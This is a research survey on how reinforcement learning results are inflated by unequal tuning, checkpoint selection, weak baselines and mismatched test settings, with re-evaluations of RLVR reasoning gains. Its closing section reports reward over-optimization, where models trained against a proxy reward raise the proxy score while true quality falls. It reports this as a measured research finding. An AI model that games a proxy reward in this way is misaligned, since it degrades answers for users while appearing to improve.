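In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning improves performance in offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of method and dataset. For six methods, they also ran the default settings of d3rlpy, a popular software library, on 25 simulated environments. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average return in the recorded data, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 with tuned settings. A new method that was no better than these six could therefore score about twice as high if its developers tuned it and ran the others at their defaults.

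Patterson and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, trying the same number of settings for every algorithm. For example, an algorithm with one hyperparameter might get six values, and an algorithm with two might get three values of one combined with two values of the other. With an automatic search, each algorithm should get the same number of search steps, training steps and seeds.

Equal counts are still only roughly fair. In this example, the second algorithm gets a much coarser search. Developers also know from months of experiments which values suit their own method, so they may choose its six values better than they choose a rival's. Patterson and colleagues accept that no exact procedure guarantees fairness.

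### Tuning and reporting on the same runs

Part of the gain from tuning is luck. In the block-stacking example, the five final scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so their average has a standard error of about 7. If the three learning rates were equally good, the best of the three averages would be about 6 points too high. With 30 equally good learning rates, it would be about 15 points too high. A team that uses the same runs to choose a setting and report its score is therefore still reporting a maximum, even if it uses the final checkpoint of every run.

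Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias, just as fresh episodes do for a chosen checkpoint. Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage procedure over tuning by hand or reporting the tuning runs, but they note that it discards the first-stage runs and that its confidence interval ignores the uncertainty about which setting is best. A hundred new runs may therefore give a very precise estimate of a mediocre setting's performance.

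One proposal is to train every hyperparameter setting about ten times and resample the results. Each round draws ten runs per setting with replacement and records the best setting's average score. The spread of these scores shows how much the result depends on the choice of setting, but their mean is still too high because each one is a maximum. Resampling also adds noise, which makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large as in a single search if the settings are equally good. Scoring each round's best setting only on the runs left out of that draw would avoid this problem.

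### Separate settings for each task

Choosing settings separately for each task, as SUNRISE did for Atari games, gives more chances to pick a setting that scored well by luck. Suppose a method has eight equally good settings, and each setting's average score on each of 26 games has a standard error e. Picking the best setting for each game inflates the overall average by 1.42e. Picking one setting for all 26 games inflates it by only 0.28e, because the errors on different games partly cancel.

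Some tasks need different settings. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), PPO settings that worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking failed at parallel parking. The researchers had to try other learning rates, enlarge the experience buffer and the minibatches, and train for longer before PPO did about as well on that task. Tuning for each task is therefore reasonable if every method is tuned this way and the report states how many trials the tuning took.

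A well-chosen shared setting can recover much of the benefit of tuning for each environment. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of trials in each environment outside their test set and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On the 25 test environments, these defaults scored 0.70, about halfway between the library's defaults and full tuning, without any trials on those environments. Patterson and colleagues describe an older compromise from Atari research, where researchers tune on five games and keep those settings for the rest.

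### Different conditions at test time

Minor test settings can affect a comparison. According to Agarwal and colleagues, DrQ's Atari tests used random actions 5% of the time, rather than the standard 0.1%. An agent has a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without a random action at the 5% rate, compared with 90% at the standard rate. Random moves occasionally free an agent that is stuck, but in many games one bad move can lose a life, so the higher rate probably lowered DrQ's scores.

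DrQ's developers would then have understated their own method's performance. But once DrQ became a baseline, its low published score favoured newer methods such as SPR. The test setting may not be the only reason SPR's lead shrank in the re-evaluation, because Agarwal and colleagues also lowered DrQ's final rate of random actions during training from 10% to 1%.

A method can also use more computation at test time. ReBRAC-v2 samples 32 possible actions at each step, adjusts them slightly, and executes the one with the highest predicted value. Sampling eight actions instead of one, without the adjustment, raised its average on six tasks by 14%. To check whether the extra computation explained ReBRAC-v2's lead, Tarasov and Katzschmann tried the same range of test-time options on three rival methods. The rivals gained at most 3 points, and the best of them reached 53.5, below ReBRAC-v2's worst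 result of 54.7. The extra computation therefore cannot explain most of the lead on those tasks.

### The best score as a function of the number of trials

A results table usually shows each method's score at the end of its search. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes a curve of the best score a team could expect after 1, 2, 3 or more trials. The curve needs no extra training because it reuses the scores from a search the team has already run.

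Suppose the team has tried N random settings, with validation scores v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_N. A score drawn at random from this list is at most vᵢ with probability i/N. All n draws are therefore at most vᵢ with probability (i/N)ⁿ, which gives the estimate

expected best after n trials = Σᵢ vᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ]

For example, suppose that five trials of method A scored 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54, and five trials of method B scored 5, 20, 40, 55 and 65. The formula gives:

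| Number of trials | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 60.3 |

Method A is better for someone who can run only one or two trials, and method B is better with three or more. A table of only the highest scores, 54 and 65, would not show this.

Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of film reviews and found that the better one depended on the number of tuning trials. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network was better with more.

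*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is itself biased and tends to be too low. The formula can draw the same trial twice, and a repeated trial cannot raise the best score. Averaging the best score over all sets of n different trials avoids this. In the example, it gives 52.0 for method A and 52.5 for method B after two trials. B now overtakes A one trial earlier, because the bias was larger for B, whose scores vary more. But an unbiased estimate can be noisier. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) cites a later comparison by Dodge and colleagues in which the original formula had the lower mean squared error and led to fewer wrong conclusions.

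Both versions assume that the team chose its settings at random, so neither works for a search in which each trial depends on earlier results. They also estimate the best validation score, which the winner's curse inflates, so the chosen model still needs a held-out test.

### Tuning offline methods with online tests

Tuning, like checkpoint selection, can bring trial and error back into offline learning. Researchers often run every trained policy in a simulator and report the best, but someone who wants to control a real chemical plant may be able to test only one or two.

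Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore adapted the "Show Your Work" curve to count the policies that a team tests online, and applied it to published results for a simulated hopping robot. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had an expected return of 1,794 with one policy tested and 2,179 with three. CQL, an offline method that makes cautious value estimates, was lower at both points, with 1,773 and 2,072. With eight policies tested, CQL was clearly ahead at 2,391, and it reached 2,832 with 30.

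The usual results table would show 2,832 for CQL and 2,179 for behavioural cloning, but the original researchers had tried 30 settings for CQL and only three for behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning is ahead when each method gets three settings, and we don't know how well it would do with 30. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own comparison with equal search budgets, on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Behavioural cloning was again competitive when few policies could be tested.

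Their curve describes the best policy found and leaves out any damage that the other policies might do during testing. They acknowledge that this limits its use in areas such as healthcare and driving.

ReBRAC-v2 is a recent example of an offline learning method tuned extensively online. Tarasov and Katzschmann tested about 600 combinations of settings on six tasks, using one seed per task. They then fixed most of the settings and tried 16 combinations of the remaining two. In both rounds they chose settings by simulator returns, and they trained the final choices with new seeds. They ran three of the competing methods with their released settings, so the amount of tuning may have differed between methods.

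The researchers also report results separately for the 40 tasks they did not use for tuning. ReBRAC-v2 averaged 74.1 on these tasks, compared with 54.2 for the best rival, so its lead does not depend on the tuning tasks. But the 40 tasks share environments and recorded data with the tuning tasks, and the researchers say some "post-selection optimism" may remain.

### Should the algorithm include its own tuning?

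*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) objects to tuning an algorithm first and reporting its performance afterwards, even if the reported runs use new seeds. It gives the example of a hypothetical algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would find the policy, so the algorithm would get a perfect score without learning anything. Ordinary tuning also supplies knowledge of the task, though less of it, such as how much exploration the task needs.

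One proposal is to evaluate only "complete" algorithms, which need no input except basic facts about the environment, such as the number of possible actions. The simplest way to complete an algorithm is to draw its settings at random from a stated distribution before each run. An algorithm may also tune itself, but it must do so within the time allowed for one run and carry nothing over to the next. Every run then counts towards the result, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty about settings.

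One objection to averaging over random settings is that practitioners do tune, and the average gives only the score after one trial on the "Show Your Work" curve. In the example above, it would favour method A by 50 to 37, although anyone who can run five trials should choose method B. Jordan and colleagues are interested in algorithms that work on new problems with little or no tuning, which matters most when simulations are slow or a bad policy could do harm. If the user can tune, the evaluation could treat a search of the size they can run as part of the algorithm.

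The result also depends on the distribution of settings. A very wide range makes an algorithm look worse, and a developer could narrow the range after months of private experiments on the same tasks. Jordan and colleagues treat knowledge of a good range as part of the algorithm. That is fair if the range also works on tasks the developer did not use to find it.

Patterson and colleagues see some value in scores with nearly ideal settings, because an algorithm that does badly even after extensive tuning probably has a problem itself. But they generally advise against reporting the best settings for each environment, because researchers can easily mislead themselves.

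### Differences in the code

Even when methods are tuned equally, a comparison cannot separate an algorithm from its implementation. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined PPO and TRPO and found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the paper introducing PPO barely described or left out. These included rescaling rewards, normalising observations and sometimes lowering the learning rate during training. Most would work with other algorithms too.

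The researchers tested both algorithms with and without such additions on three simulated walking and hopping tasks. They searched for good settings for each version and trained at least 80 agents for each average:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
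| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with additions and TRPO without them, and PPO wins by 501, 470 and 220 points on three tasks. When neither has the additions, PPO loses by 56 points on Walker2d and wins by 99 and 88 on the other two. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the additions.

TRPO's win over PPO on Humanoid when both have additions is less convincing. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO and gave it one extra, while PPO used the combination from an existing code library. The comparison without additions avoids this imbalance.

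### Do these findings still hold?

Recent studies of simulated control still find that settings greatly affect performance. For *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, researchers trained PPO to defend a simulated computer network, with 20 agents per setting. Changing one hyperparameter drastically affected performance after 2.5 million steps. Two of the modified versions were still improving at that point, so training length could also affect which setting looks best.

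Omi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. On tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the methods took longer to settle, so a budget large enough to find a good policy may be too small to compare methods reliably.

Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset. This figure somewhat exaggerates the importance of settings, because each trial was a separate training run, so the variation between settings included the usual variation between runs. The search also covered many poor settings. Among the best quarter, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds. Once a team has found a good range of settings, running more seeds may be as useful as trying more settings.

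Omi and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered most for every method they ran on Atari games, but on continuous tasks the most important hyperparameter depended on the method and often on the dataset. A team that tunes only the learning rate of its baselines may therefore leave their most important hyperparameter untuned.

Unequal tuning also affects ablation studies. ReBRAC-v2 uses three penalties to keep its actions close to the recorded ones. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed one and changed nothing else, the average score on six tasks fell from 63.7 to 49.1. After they retuned the strength of the other two penalties and trained with new seeds, the average was 59.7, so nearly three quarters of the removed penalty's apparent benefit had disappeared.

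## Do reinforcement learning gains in language model reasoning survive re-evaluation?

Some of these gains survive re-evaluation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that learned through RLVR to reason at length before answering. Many teams then applied similar training to smaller open models and reported large gains on competition mathematics. When other researchers retested the released models, some gains held up and others nearly disappeared. In several papers, the published score for the model before RLVR was too low, which made the gain look larger.

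### What thirty questions can show

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Two extra correct answers look like a gain of almost 7 points.

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and a team puts all m questions to it k times. The variance of its average score has two parts:

[mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (m·k) + [variance of pᵢ] / m

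Running the model through the exam more times reduces the sampling noise on these particular questions, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. That uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to know how well the model does competition mathematics in general.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran a small model called R1-Distill-1.5B through AIME 2024 ten times. (The R1-Distill models are smaller models that learned to imitate R1's written reasoning.) It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between passes. With those two numbers, the formula gives these standard errors:

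| Passes through the exam | For these 30 questions | For similar questions in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 6.7 points |

Published error bars usually correspond to the middle column. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), for example, gives a standard error on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 passes and 0.7 with 64. Averaging over many passes has become common, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses 32 on its smaller tests. A comparison between two models on the same exam is more precise than the last column suggests, because an easy or hard set of questions tends to shift both scores in the same direction. But a training method may still happen to suit those 30 questions.

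A single evaluation run can easily misrank methods with similar scores. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten strategies for prompting a model 30 times each. On one question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs. Scores still varied when the model always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling of words cannot be the only cause of the variation.

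### Settings that move a score without any training

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, on AMC 2023 (40 questions from an easier competition) and on MATH500 (500 assorted problems). Across 20 evaluation seeds, which change only how a model samples its answers and not its trained weights, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC.

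Changing the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the more probable words, moved them by up to 8. A short limit on answer length also lowered scores, because responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Instruction-tuned models did worse without the chat template, the standard formatting they had seen around users' questions in training.

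The researchers also ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across the clusters. If each score is an average of ten passes, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five scores, so the hardware or its software probably had some effect.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, looked at details that papers rarely mention. They used R1-Distill models of four sizes and averaged 64 answers per question:

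| Change to the test | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| None (the same test again) | at most 1.4 points |
| Instruction placed before the question instead of after it | under 2 points |
| Model split across two GPUs instead of one | under 2 points |
| Another published version of the AIME questions | up to 3.9 points |
| Different order of options, or position of the right answer, on GPQA | mostly over 5 points |

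The second and third rows are hard to distinguish from noise. The versions of AIME differ in how they describe diagrams, and models usually did better with the full description. The last row matters because some evaluation software always lists the correct answer first, and the models did best when it was in that position.

If every pass reuses one fixed seed, the passes soon stop adding new information, so their average looks stable but may still be far from the model's true score. Trying 16 such seeds on R1-Distill-1.5B and keeping the best would raise the AIME score by about 8.5 points (1.77 × 4.8) without any training.

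Test settings can reverse a result. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points above its baseline when it always chose the most probable word, but 23.6 points below the baseline with "thinking mode" on.

The same guide contains a discrepancy that Verma has not resolved. One checkpoint of a search agent, a model that looks things up to answer questions, averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and about 23.1% in a later one, both with 500 questions per dataset. Even for a single dataset of that size, a 7.7-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The two tests probably differed in some way, but nobody has established how. The checkpoint ranked first both times, and Verma relies on the ranking but not on either average.

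### Retesting the released models

After measuring these effects, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a range of published models with the same software and the same type of hardware. They averaged ten passes on the small exams and three on the larger tests, and they chose the temperature and top-p separately for each model. The table shows scores before and after the extra training:

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
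| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
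| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these almost entirely disappeared on re-evaluation. DeepScaleR's gains on the two AIME exams were each more than three times their standard error on those questions. Open Reasoner Zero also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests in the study.

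Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only model based on R1-Distill-1.5B whose gains were robust. That may be a little harsh. One of their charts compares the models' average scores with the spread of R1-Distill's individual passes, but an average of ten passes is much more precise than a single pass. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, and FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain on AIME 2025 is about 2.3. These gains may be real, although it would be hard to show that they hold for competition questions in general.

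Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 7 and 10 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the older exam. The models' developers might have chosen checkpoints or settings that suited AIME 2024. Another possibility is that the base model had already been trained on older problems. Reinforcement learning could then raise the score by making partly memorized answers more likely, which would not help on a new exam.

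Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found signs of such contamination. They gave models the first 80% of each problem and tested whether the models could complete the problem and answer it correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did both for 58% of MATH500 problems but for none from AIME 2025. A Llama model did both for only 2.8% of MATH500 problems. AIME is much harder than MATH500, so difficulty may explain part of the gap between Qwen's two results.

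The supervised models did better on new questions. OpenThinker gained about 18 points on each AIME exam by imitating reasoning written by R1. This is good evidence for that kind of training, but it does not show that supervised learning beats reinforcement learning in general, because R1 was a far stronger model and had acquired its reasoning through reinforcement learning. Some supervised results were also disappointing. OpenThinker's successor scored much higher than OpenThinker on AIME but fell from 55.6 to 46.9 on OlympiadBench, which was not among the tests in its announcement.

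Every row describes one released model. Judging the training methods would take several runs of each, as it does in games and robotics.

### Choosing the checkpoint on the reported test

Tu and colleagues also retested well-known models, with 32 answers per question. These are the AIME 2024 results:

| Model | Published | Retested | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | 46.7 | 30.9 | −15.8 |
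| STILL-3 (1.5B) | 39.3 | 31.5 | −7.9 |
| Polaris (7B) | 72.6 | 66.5 | −6.1 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 43.1 | 38.5 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (1.5B) | 48.1 | 45.6 | −2.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| DAPO (32B) | 50.0 | 51.6 | +1.6 |

Six of the seven AIME 2024 scores fell on re-evaluation. On other mathematics tests, the published score was higher than the re-evaluated score in only two of seven comparisons. Choosing checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores would produce this pattern, but different prompts and sampling settings could too. Tu and colleagues treat the differences as evidence that scores are sensitive to the test setup and do not attribute them to selection.

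Only papers that state their checkpoint selection rule provide direct evidence of selection. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) saves a checkpoint every 20 steps and by default reports the one with "the best average performance on 6 benchmarks". The main results use the same six benchmarks, which include AIME 2024 and 2025. A run of 1,000 steps offers 50 checkpoints, and choosing the best one boosts the trained model's reported score. The untrained model's score gets no such boost because it has only one checkpoint.

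The boost from checkpoint selection is probably small in this case, because the average over six benchmarks is much less noisy than a single AIME score. Given the variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for similar models, picking the best of 50 equally good checkpoints would inflate the average by about 1 point. Checkpoint selection therefore cannot explain most of the 20.4-point average gain that Wang and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,209 problems.

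In some experiments, the researchers instead report the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, which allows much more inflation. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.8% on AIME 2024 at the checkpoint with the best overall average, and 34.6% at the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2024. With eight answers per question, noise could account for about 4 of the 8.8 points of difference. The rest suggests that the checkpoints really differed on these 30 questions, though they might not differ on others. The researchers say their conclusions are similar under both selection rules.

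*ReSI-Math* (2026) selected checkpoints using 192 problems, 96 from MATH500 and 96 from a second benchmark, then reported scores on both full benchmarks, so the selection and test problems partly overlap. The paper acknowledges "a small optimistic selection bias" and adds scores that exclude the 192 problems. It is probably right that the bias is small. If 20 checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the selected checkpoint's score on the 192 problems would be about 5 points too high. Only a fifth of MATH500 is affected, so the full benchmark score would be about 1 point too high.

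A smaller selection set can make scores more misleading. Verma compared checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, and one checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, but only 55.6% when tested on 500 questions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two models trained with reinforcement learning. For each, the shipped checkpoint had the highest score of its run on a test of only 19 items. That score is a poor estimate of how well the product works, though choosing a product this way can be sensible, especially since each run had a stretch of consecutive checkpoints that passed at least 18 items.

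Other recent papers avoid the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares final checkpoints on prompts not used for training, checkpoint selection or stopping, and *AIPO* (2026) selects checkpoints on a separate validation split.

### Baselines that were too low

Understating the untrained model's score inflates the apparent gain just as much as overstating the trained model's score. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores in seven popular papers with official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers' baselines were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the corrected baseline.

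One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH500 when training rewarded correct answers and 21.4 points when the rewards were random. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the untrained model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against that higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6 points.

In the public discussion of the critique, a reader objected that this subtraction mixes two test setups. A better setup might also raise the trained model's score. If it adds 15 points to both models, the gain is still 21 points. The critics agreed that both models should be rerun, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights had not been released. The critique therefore leaves the size of the gains uncertain but does not show that they are absent.

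Where trained weights were available, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated both the base and trained models. Oat-Zero, which was trained from the same Qwen model, still scored 15 points higher than that model on MATH500. Better testing therefore does not remove every gain over this base model.

Wang and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model. Saving the untrained model in the numerical format used for the trained checkpoints was enough to raise its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 39.6% and its AMC score from 28.1% to 34.7%. Wang and colleagues used the lower scores as their baseline because they considered the resaved copy's scores partly random.

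They also trained the small model with no reward for correct answers, using only a term that encourages varied output. Its MATH500 score rose to 63.4%, compared with 74.8% for the full method in the same experiments. Both figures come from the best checkpoint for that benchmark. So roughly 27 points of the full method's 39-point gain did not require information about which answers were right. The researchers suggest that much of the improvement from some training examples comes from fixing the format of the answers. A model may work out the right number but fail to present it in a form the scoring software recognises.

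This makes the comparison with an untrained model ambiguous. Learning to finish an answer properly is a real improvement for a user, but a better prompt may achieve the same thing with less compute. A fair baseline for a claim about reasoning should include a good prompt, enough room to answer, and software that recognises correct answers in several formats.

### Equal numbers of attempts

A comparison can also give the trained model more attempts than the baseline. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, this is 34% with 8 attempts and 96% with 64. Comparing one model's pass@8 with another's pass@1 could therefore show a large gain even if the two models were identical.

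Tu and colleagues say such mismatches recur in RLVR papers. They ask researchers to test both models with the same number of attempts (k) and the same sampling settings, and to plot accuracy against k. Averaging the scores of k attempts, usually written avg@k, is harmless by comparison because it measures first-attempt accuracy more precisely without raising it on average.

Matching the attempts can change the apparent benefit of training. Hochlehnert and colleagues subtracted the starting model's score from the trained model's at the same k:

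| Trained model | Exam | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| s1.1-7B (supervised) | AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |
| s1.1-7B (supervised) | AIME 2025 | +11.9 | +10.5 | +10.4 |

On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's training mainly made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt at problems it could already solve within ten. The supervised model also solved more problems within ten attempts. DeepScaleR's one-attempt gain on AIME 2025 is 4.4 points here but 8.0 in the study's main results, so even careful averages on this exam can differ by several points.

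One objection to pass@k is that a model with many attempts may guess the right answer, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by removing problems that a model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30 problems. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest of these. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

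A user who sees only one answer benefits from a higher score on the first attempt (pass@1). The base model's ability to solve a problem once in 64 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the correct answer. Comparing the two models at the same number of attempts helps show whether training added new abilities, but a gain at pass@1 can be real and useful even if training added none.

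Training can also change how often a model tries to answer. When Tu and colleagues tested models on factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. A plain count of correct answers could therefore rise just because the model attempts more questions. A supervised R1-Distill model of the same size behaved almost identically, so this effect is not specific to reinforcement learning. Accuracy on shared questions rose between two much larger models, from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3 to 34.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

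### Letting the base model practise

Base models may do badly on a benchmark partly because its format and style of question are unfamiliar. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave base and trained models the same two stages of reinforcement learning before testing them. The first stage used one problem with a known answer. The second used the benchmark's own questions without their answers, and rewarded each model for the answer it gave most often.

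Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can work surprisingly well, even though nobody tells the model which answer is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many other numbers. The right answer is then the most common one, so training can make it much more frequent.

In the published scores, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.07 points above the base model. After all the models were given practice, the gap almost vanished, and the base model outscored several of the trained versions. R1-Distill kept a consistent lead, which suggests that it had learned something from imitating a stronger model that practice did not provide.

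Memorising particular test questions cannot explain much of the improvement. Wang and Heckel trained models on one half of MATH500, and the models scored nearly the same on that half as on the other.

The 27-point gap comes from the original papers, while the later scores come from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so some of the gap may have closed because the test setup changed. The practised base model has also been through reinforcement learning, on questions from the benchmark, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning has no effect. It suggests that many published training recipes achieve about as much on these benchmarks as a short, inexpensive round of practice.

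How much a model gains from reinforcement learning probably depends on what it already knows. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting results on single-example training and inaccurate rewards to how well the model and the task are aligned. Much of the dispute concerns Qwen models on mathematics, where the base model is unusually strong and may have seen some of the test problems.

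### Which gains remain?

The best-supported gains are those where independent researchers have tested both the starting model and the trained one, ideally on an exam newer than the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues provide such pairs for DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero. Tu and colleagues retested two other strong models, and Sun and colleagues measured the R1-Distill models that those two started from. Combining the studies gives these gains in first-attempt accuracy:

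| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tests of the two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | +8.3 | +8.0 | Same study |
| Open Reasoner Zero (7B) | +16.4 | +15.7 | Same study |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (1.5B) | +14.4 | +10.2 | Different studies |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | +8.1 | +14.0 | Different studies |

The last two rows are less certain because the two studies used different setups, which can change scores by several points. But the gains are large on both exams. The R1-Distill models came out shortly before AIME 2025, so they cannot have learned its questions. AceReason-Nemotron gained more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, the opposite of what overfitting to the older exam would produce.

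Open Reasoner Zero's gain depends more on how well the researchers tested its starting model. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved almost nothing on AIME, but some of its failures may have come from not finishing an answer or not formatting it correctly. That explanation is harder to apply to the trained model's advantage over Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which was 7.4 points on AIME 2024 and 8.4 on AIME 2025.

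The retested models date from 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters. The retests show that RLVR can substantially raise first-attempt accuracy on mathematics at that scale, but not how much it contributes to the largest models now in use. Outside researchers rarely have the weights of those models from both before and after RLVR.

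## Are the reported differences between RLHF and preference-training methods real?

Some of the reported differences are real, but many hold only for one model size, one judge or one stopping point. RLHF and DPO have no function that checks whether an answer is correct, as RLVR does. Both rely on a proxy for what people would think of the answers, and the proxy's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Which of two methods ranks higher can therefore depend on how long each was trained and which judge graded the results.

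### Reward over-optimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

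They related these scores to the model's distance from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's own answers y to prompts x. Here π is the trained model and π₀ the starting model, and the divergence is zero if the two are identical. With d = √KL, the gain in the gold score after reinforcement learning roughly followed

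R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constant α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n.

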